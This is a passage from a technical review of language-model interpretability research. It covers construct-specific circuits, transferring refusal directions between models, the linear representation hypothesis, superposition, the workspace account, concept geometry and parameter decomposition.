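The two models ranked the constructs similarly, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the fraction peaked around layers 17–19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6–7 of 32 in DeepSeek. The models also differed in how much their Python and Rust circuits overlapped. The loop circuits shared 53% of the smaller circuit's neurons in DeepSeek and 34% in Qwen. The function-definition circuits shared 15% in DeepSeek and 4% in Qwen.

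Wilam concludes that different models have dedicated circuits for the same constructs, but that the circuits differ in where they are and how they develop across layers. The evidence that the constructs are the same is reasonable, although some of the overlap may come from using the same prompts for both models. Wilam argues that a construct gets a larger fraction when its keyword is less ambiguous, and ambiguity depends partly on the programming language. Mean fractions were two to three times higher in Rust, which has stricter syntax.

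The difference in layers is harder to interpret. Wilam counted a neuron as active if its absolute value exceeded 0.5, in every layer of both models. If typical activations are larger in one model or layer than in another, the peak could move without any change in where the model processes the construct. In Qwen, probes distinguished real constructs from bare keywords with at least 97.6% accuracy in every layer, so the peak doesn't mark where the information first appears.

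Wilam also describes a double dissociation in Qwen, but it is a single dissociation in the usual sense, because Wilam disabled only the neurons specific to a construct and compared the effects on the two kinds of prompt. The dissociation was clear for four of the seven Python constructs in the reported results, and Wilam didn't repeat the test on DeepSeek.

### Carrying a direction into another model

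Directions can transfer between models even when their layers don't match. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, studied 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They then carried a refusal direction through the map and measured

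recovery = (effect of carried direction − effect of no direction) / (effect of target's own direction − effect of no direction)

Suppose a model normally refuses no harmless requests, but refuses 90% of them with its own direction and 45% with the carried one. The recovery is then 45/90, or 50%.

When the researchers fitted the map on ordinary questions, average recovery was 54%. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised it to 102%. Random directions recovered at most 1%, so disturbing the target model doesn't by itself explain the effect.

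Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a coverage score, which measures how much of a direction lies in the part of the space where the map has data. Suppose the direction is (3, 4) and the activations on the map's prompts vary only in the first coordinate. The covered part has length 3 and the whole direction has length 5, so the score is 0.6, ignoring a small correction used when fitting the map. In the experiments, recovery of refusal averaged 99% when coverage was at least 0.95 and 4% when it was below 0.8.

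A map between two models may cover a topic well enough for reading questions but not for judging answers to them. The researchers also transferred a direction that scores possible answers by correctness. The map's ordinary questions included 600 from the ARC exam dataset, yet the transferred direction recovered only 16% of the improvement in accuracy on ARC. The map's data contained only questions, but the direction was applied to a question followed by a possible answer. Adding unlabelled answers to that data raised recovery to 88%.

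The best layer also varied between models. Qwen2.5-72B's own refusal direction never caused refusals of harmless requests at a quarter or half of the model's depth, but always did at three quarters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate was 100% at half the depth and 6% at three quarters. This supports Wilam's advice to find the relevant layers separately in each model, even if the difference between the two code models partly reflects the threshold.

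Armstrong and colleagues didn't test whether two directions transferred into the same model still affect different operations, so their results don't show that a dissociation transfers. They could test this by transferring the harmfulness and refusal directions from Qwen2 to Llama 3, using a map fitted on prompts from the reply inversion task. If the dissociation transfers, the harmfulness direction should change Llama 3's answer about harm, while the refusal direction should make it refuse without changing that answer. The method hasn't been tested on circuits, so researchers still have to search each new model for separate copying heads or separate arithmetic circuits.

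## How existing theories fare against the evidence

None of the five accounts below was designed to explain functional modularity. Most of them describe what a representation is or how to find one, so their predictions about a change of operation have to be derived from their definitions.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a model represents concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give it a precise form for the last step of a language model, where the model chooses the next word:

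P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

Here the embedding λ(x) is the final vector that the model computes for the context x, and γ(y) is the unembedding's vector for the word y. This embedding is different from the input embedding, which turns a token into a vector.

In this framework, a concept is something about the output that can vary on its own, such as whether the next word is male or female. Each concept has two representations. The unembedding representation γ̄ is the direction shared by differences between words, such as γ("queen") − γ("king"). The embedding representation λ̄ is the direction shared by differences between contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", which should differ only in how likely the next word is to be female.

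If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are proportional to λ(x)·γ̄, so γ̄ works as a probe. Adding λ̄ to λ(x) makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing any concept that can vary independently of gender, so λ̄ works as a steering vector. Language is one such concept, because French has both "roi" and "reine". Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable when every combination of their values exists, as with gender and language.

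Measuring the angle between directions requires an inner product, and training doesn't single one out. If someone multiplied every word vector by an invertible matrix and every context vector by its inverse transpose, the angles could change but every probability would stay the same. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product that puts causally separable concepts at right angles, the causal inner product:

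⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the vocabulary. The same matrix turns a concept's probe into its steering vector:

λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄

The formula assumes that knowing the language of a word picked at random from the vocabulary reveals almost nothing about its gender, and that the same is true of other causally separable concepts. Other inner products meet the same conditions, and the researchers use this one because it is simple.

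Suppose a vocabulary has only four words, with vectors (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". The gender direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1), which are 45° apart by the usual measure. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

Cov(γ) = [0.5, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25]

Cov(γ)⁻¹ = [4, −4; −4, 8]

The two directions are at right angles under the causal inner product. The steering vector for gender is (4, −4). Steering with this vector avoids a side effect of steering with the gender direction itself.

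| Vector added to the context's vector | Change in the log-odds of "queen" over "king" | Change in the log-odds of "roi" over "king" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the probe for gender | +1 | +1 |
| (4, −4), the steering vector for gender | +4 | 0 |

A concept therefore has two directions, one for reading and one for writing. This resembles the earlier example of a probe and a mean difference, except that the covariance here comes from the vocabulary rather than a model's activations.

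Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B. The differences between paired words pointed in a common direction for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding enough of the steering vector for gender changed the most likely next word after "Long live the" from "king" to "queen". Most pairs of concepts were also nearly at right angles under the causal inner product. A later paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), extends the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a word is about an animal.

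The right angles are the weakest part of this evidence. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object that the geometry in both papers appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and rescaling by the covariance can push directions further apart. The steering results don't have this problem, because a random direction wouldn't turn "king" into "queen".

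### One passage, two output concepts

The framework predicts that a steering vector for the language a model writes in should not change which language it names, and vice versa. Writing in Spanish or French is a choice between words such as "rey" and "roi", while naming the language in an English answer is a choice between "Spanish" and "French". A model can also name either language in Spanish, as "español" or "francés", so all the combinations exist and the two concepts are causally separable.

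That fits the J-lens swap, which changed the named language but not the continuation. It also predicts the missing reverse result, in which an intervention changes the continuation's language but not the named language.

But the theory does this by treating the two as different concepts, and it has no way to express that both depend on the passage being in Spanish. It also describes only the last step. Park and colleagues say they don't address the activations of intermediate layers, where the researchers made their swaps. A model with one middle-layer state for "this passage is Spanish" and a model with two could have the same output directions, so the theory can't be used to determine how many such states a model has.

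*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in what they count as the same representation. Probes and steering vectors transform differently under a change of coordinates, as they did in the transfers between models, so the cosine between them depends on a choice of inner product that researchers often don't state.

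Interventions are more trustworthy than angles partly because their effects don't depend on the choice of coordinates. If new coordinates turn every activation h into Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av. Since A(h + v) = Ah + Av, adding Av in the new coordinates has the same effect on behaviour as adding v in the old ones. But the cosine between two steering vectors, such as Function Vectors for antonyms in two question formats, can change.

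An attention head decides where to attend by taking dot products between two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. Multiplying the queries by a matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose can change the angles among the keys without changing the model's outputs, so those angles aren't a property of what the model computes. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles are still facts about a particular trained model. Generalising from them requires showing that they are stable across training runs.

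### Superposition and the strong feature hypothesis

A second account describes the whole activation rather than one concept at a time:

h = b + Σ xᵢWᵢ

Each Wᵢ is a direction that stands for a feature, xᵢ is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Under superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap.

Overlap between features should give interventions graded side effects. If two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, pushing an activation by 10 along one also moves it by 3 along the other. A very strong swap of "Spanish" might therefore change an operation that reads a different, overlapping direction. In the invented example at the start, tripling the strength of a swap made the continuation French on 70% of trials. Superposition could explain this even if naming and continuation read different directions, as long as those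 directions overlap.

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) separates this picture into claims of different strength. The weak linear hypothesis is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and Smith thinks the evidence supports it well. The strong version is that all or nearly all of them are. Monosemanticity is the further assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If the strong version and monosemanticity are both true, a long enough list of features completely describes the model.

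The strong hypothesis gives each direction one meaning, but it allows several directions to have the same meaning. A complete list of directions could contain two entries for "Spanish", one that the model uses for naming and one for continuing. To predict that every operation on a concept uses the same direction, the hypothesis needs the extra assumption that no concept appears twice. The results on naming and continuation count against the hypothesis and this assumption taken together. Without the assumption, the hypothesis doesn't predict whether a change of operation changes the direction.

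A list of a model's features would leave out how they interact. When Qwen-2.5-1.5B checks the sum in "5 + 8 = 16. So she has 16 apples", the list might include a feature for the correct next digit, 3, and a feature for two numbers matching. Both entries would be accurate, but they wouldn't show that the model's verdict on the sum depends on the match, or that the 3 appears in layers too high for the comparison to use it.

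This supports Smith's view that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. Smith gives an example from small Pythia models, where features in one grammatical circuit seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Judged only by the texts that activated them most strongly, the same features appeared to have a more specific role. A label based on those texts would have missed what the features did in the circuit.

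Smith has two further objections to a complete list. Some features may be internal bookkeeping, like the counter in a program's loop, with no meaning in terms of the input or output. Others may combine simpler features. A model that represents three colours and three shapes separately needs six features, but a method that looks for too many features can return nine, one for each coloured shape. The three red shapes could look like separate instantiations of "red" when the model has only one.

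### Knowledge without a feature

Smith's deepest objection, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a model might know something without representing it anywhere in particular. Suppose a chess player decides how to move a knight by looking up a mental rule. Something then has to apply the rule, and if that also required a rule, the chain would never end. At some point the player must be disposed to move knights correctly without consulting a rule. Dennett calls this tacit representation.

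The chess program AlphaZero is a similar example. It may prefer one move to another because that move scored better in a long search through possible continuations. The decision exists somewhere in the program, but there may be no place that holds the reasons for it.

A model that ends its lines at the right width could have a state for the number of characters so far, or it could have many small circuits that together make a line break more likely as the line fills up. In the second case, there would be no single direction for the count outside the J-space for a researcher to find and swap. That absence wouldn't mean that the stated count and the line break share a representation. An instantiation can be a mechanism as well as a state, so the strong hypothesis would undercount the ways a model carries a concept.

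Smith thinks feature-finding is still useful for showing that a model represents something. The objections matter more for claims that something is absent, such as the claim that a model is safe because nobody found a dangerous feature in it.

### The workspace account

Unlike the accounts so far, the workspace account distinguishes between kinds of operation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defends a partial analogy with global workspace theory, in which the brain has a shared channel with limited capacity. On this view, a model keeps a small set of representations in a common format that many circuits can read, while a much larger amount of routine processing runs without them. The model should be able to report these representations, reason with them, use them in many operations and bring them up when instructed to.

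The researchers tested the last of these by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", "orange" topped the J-lens readouts in a range of layers, and in the final layers the readouts switched to the rest of the word. When they told the model to ignore a topic, the topic still appeared more often than with no instruction. The model can evidently copy a sentence while its J-space holds unrelated content, as one would expect of a routine operation.

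The account predicts that two flexible operations on a concept will share a representation, while a routine operation may use its own. It does not predict whether two routine operations share anything. The results on country questions, naming and continuation fit the account, but they come from the research that proposed it, so refusal is a more independent test.

Chat models are trained extensively to refuse, so refusal might count as a routine operation. If so, changing the shared representation of harm should change a model's statements about a request but not whether it refuses. But Zhao and colleagues found that adding the harmfulness direction could change both. This result fits the account only if refusal is a flexible operation or the harmfulness direction isn't part of the shared format.

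The J-space may be involved in refusals, because after the training that turns a base model into an assistant, safety concerns appear there while the model is still reading the user's message. But nobody has checked whether these states produce refusals. A researcher could test this by swapping the J-lens vectors for "dangerous" and "safe" while a model reads a request, then comparing its verdict on the request with its decision to refuse.

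This would test the account only if someone classified refusal as flexible or routine beforehand. Using dependence on the J-space to classify it would be circular, but the claim of limited capacity suggests a way to classify it by behaviour. If a model has to hold a growing list of unrelated ideas internally, its flexible operations should get worse but its routine ones should not. The model could reread the list in its prompt instead, so a researcher would also have to check that the ideas stayed active internally.

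### Concepts as clouds of points

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, question the assumption that a concept has a fixed vector at all. They define a concept as a cloud of points, one for each context in which the word appears. If r(w, c) is the activation at the word w in context c, then changing the context from a neutral one, c₀, to another one moves the concept by

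φ(w, c) = r(w, c) − r(w, c₀)

The neutral prompt was "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word. Five other prompts asked the model to think of the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. The researchers measured these movements for about 1,000 words, using base models from a set of 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

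Words differed systematically in how far and in which direction they moved. In the four models with detailed results, words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and concrete words moved in more uniform directions than abstract ones (−0.21 to −0.41). These correlations are modest, so most of the variation has other causes.

A change of context seems to move all the words partly in a shared direction and partly in directions specific to each word. Hu and colleagues conclude that no single direction dominates, but their measure of spread suggests a larger shared component than this implies. It corresponds to a typical angle of 38–50° between a word's movement and the average movement, compared with about 90° for random directions. At 38–50°, roughly 40–60% of a movement's squared length lies along the average direction.

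The individual part is similar enough across models to allow predictions. Suppose that in Qwen, the movement of "wolf" has a cosine of 0.9 with that of "dog" and 0.1 with that of "justice". If "dog" moves by (2, 1) in Llama and "justice" by (0, −3), the predicted movement of "wolf" in Llama is the weighted average

0.9 × (2, 1) + 0.1 × (0, −3) = (1.8, 0.6)

When the researchers used hundreds of words instead of two, these predictions were clearly better than predictions made with shuffled weights, even after they subtracted the average movement.

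If a change of operation works like a change of context, it should move a concept without changing its relations to other concepts. One can test this with Function Vectors by treating question format as the context and relations such as antonym and synonym as the concepts. The vectors cluster by format, which is consistent with a change of format moving all of these concepts together by a large amount.

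The evidence is mixed on whether the relations keep the same positions relative to one another when the format changes. Within multiple choice, antonym and category vectors were hard to tell apart, but the outputs of three influential heads clustered by relation. Seven relations form 21 pairs, so a researcher could compute each pair's similarity in both formats and correlate the two sets of similarities. A high correlation would support a single structure that shifts as a whole when the format changes, while a low one would suggest that the model represents the relations differently in multiple choice.

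Even a high correlation wouldn't show that the two formats use a shared component, because the account describes where activations are, not how later layers use them. Hu and colleagues report no interventions, and their prompts vary how a word is framed rather than the task the model performs with it. Each activation is also a single point in the cloud, even if naming depends on one part of the activation and continuing depends on another. The account therefore explains why vectors for one concept can look different, but another theory is needed to determine how many instantiations there are.

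### Decomposing the parameters

The remaining account starts with the model's weights. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that methods for breaking down activations usually replace parts of a network with simpler functions of a different form. This makes it hard to relate an explanation to the parameters that do the computing, and so to edit them predictably. Their method instead writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

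W = Σ uvᵀ + Δ

where Δ is a small remainder. A component uvᵀ turns an activation h into (v·h)u, so it measures how much of the direction v the activation contains and writes that amount along u. Reading and writing directions are separate from the start.

Adversarial parameter decomposition looks for components that are as simple as possible, with only a few needed on any one input. Removing any combination of the unneeded components must leave the output unchanged. Suppose that, on some input, component A adds 3 to a score and component B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score, so the method should count both as needed. The method is called adversarial because, during training, a search tries to find the combination of removals that changes the output most.

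The method was applied to a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Some of the resulting components work together across several attention heads, so methods that treat each head as a unit would miss them. The components were also used to rewrite the part of the model that predicts emoticons.

On this account, two operations share a mechanism if they need the same components. They can share a concept without sharing components if different components read the same direction v. The method could therefore test whether separate circuits for predicting ice and choosing a coat read the same representation of "cold". None of the other accounts distinguishes shared mechanisms from shared concepts so directly.

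Copying an English word creates a difficulty, however. Llama-2-7b can do it by copying tokens or by copying meaning, and it still succeeds when researchers disable either set of heads alone. Suppose it fails when both sets are disabled. The method must then count at least one route as needed, because removing both would change the output. But if it always keeps one route, it can remove any part of the other without changing the output. Since the method is designed to count as few components as possible, it could report one route and leave out the other, although the model has both.

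This follows from the criteria rather than from an experiment, and it assumes that the routes are perfect substitutes. If each route instead adds a little to the probability of the right word, removing either would change the output slightly, and the method might count both. Nonsense tokens and translation would still reveal the two routes separately. The problem arises only on inputs that either route can handle, where the smallest sufficient explanation may leave out part of what the model is doing.

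Braun and colleagues also assume some modularity, because if a network used all its mechanisms equally on every input, there would be no separate parts to find. How well a few components reproduce the output must still be tested empirically. But their model is about 100 times smaller than Llama-2-7b, and it is not yet known whether the answer is the same for models that translate and do arithmetic.

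### The case for many mechanisms

A pluralist would say that no single theory will explain all these results because models use many kinds of mechanism. Some attention heads copy tokens regardless of meaning, and others compare digits. The same direction carries a country's identity across several questions, while Llama 3.1 70B seems to have memorised the alphabet. Yao and colleagues cite research in which a model computes with days and months using a circle in two dimensions, so a single direction is not enough.

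Training gives no obvious reason to expect anything tidier, because it rewards whatever reduces errors and doesn't require the same solution twice. Smith quotes the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who wrote that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. Smith finds this a little defeatist but worth taking seriously.

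Although models use a variety of mechanisms, a theory could still explain when a model uses each one. It might start with the rule that an operation uses a concept's shared representation unless a mechanism that takes less computation gives the same answer on most of the training text. The table applies the rule to five comparisons.

| Operations | Cheaper alternative | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
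| Naming Spanish, and continuing in it | Continuing from the preceding Spanish words | Separate | Single dissociation |
| Computing a sum, and checking it | Checking whether two written numbers match | Separate | Separate circuits |
| Translating words, and copying nonsense tokens | Copying by matching tokens | Separate | Double dissociation in Llama-2-7b |
| Giving a country's capital, and its continent | None obvious | Shared | One swap can change both answers |
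| Giving an antonym, and choosing one from a list | None obvious | Shared | Unclear |

The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the rule was formulated after the results were known. "Cheaper" also needs a definition that doesn't depend on what the model does, such as the size of the smallest network that can learn the alternative. And a pluralist could reply that exceptions will accumulate until the theory is only a list. Smith makes a similar point about features by citing a Borges story in which a man with a perfect memory gives every number its own name and can't see why this isn't a number system.

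A rule like this could still gain some credibility by correctly predicting the effect of a change in training. Researchers could train Qwen-2.5-1.5B to check solutions in which the two written numbers always match but half of the sums are wrong. Comparing digits would no longer reveal the errors, so the model's verdict should start to depend on the sum it computes itself. Replacing the 13 it computes internally with another number should then change whether it accepts 13 as the answer to 5 + 8.

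However, the model might use another shortcut. An odd number plus an even number is always odd, so it could reject 16 without computing the sum. The test would need wrong answers that are also odd, such as 15.
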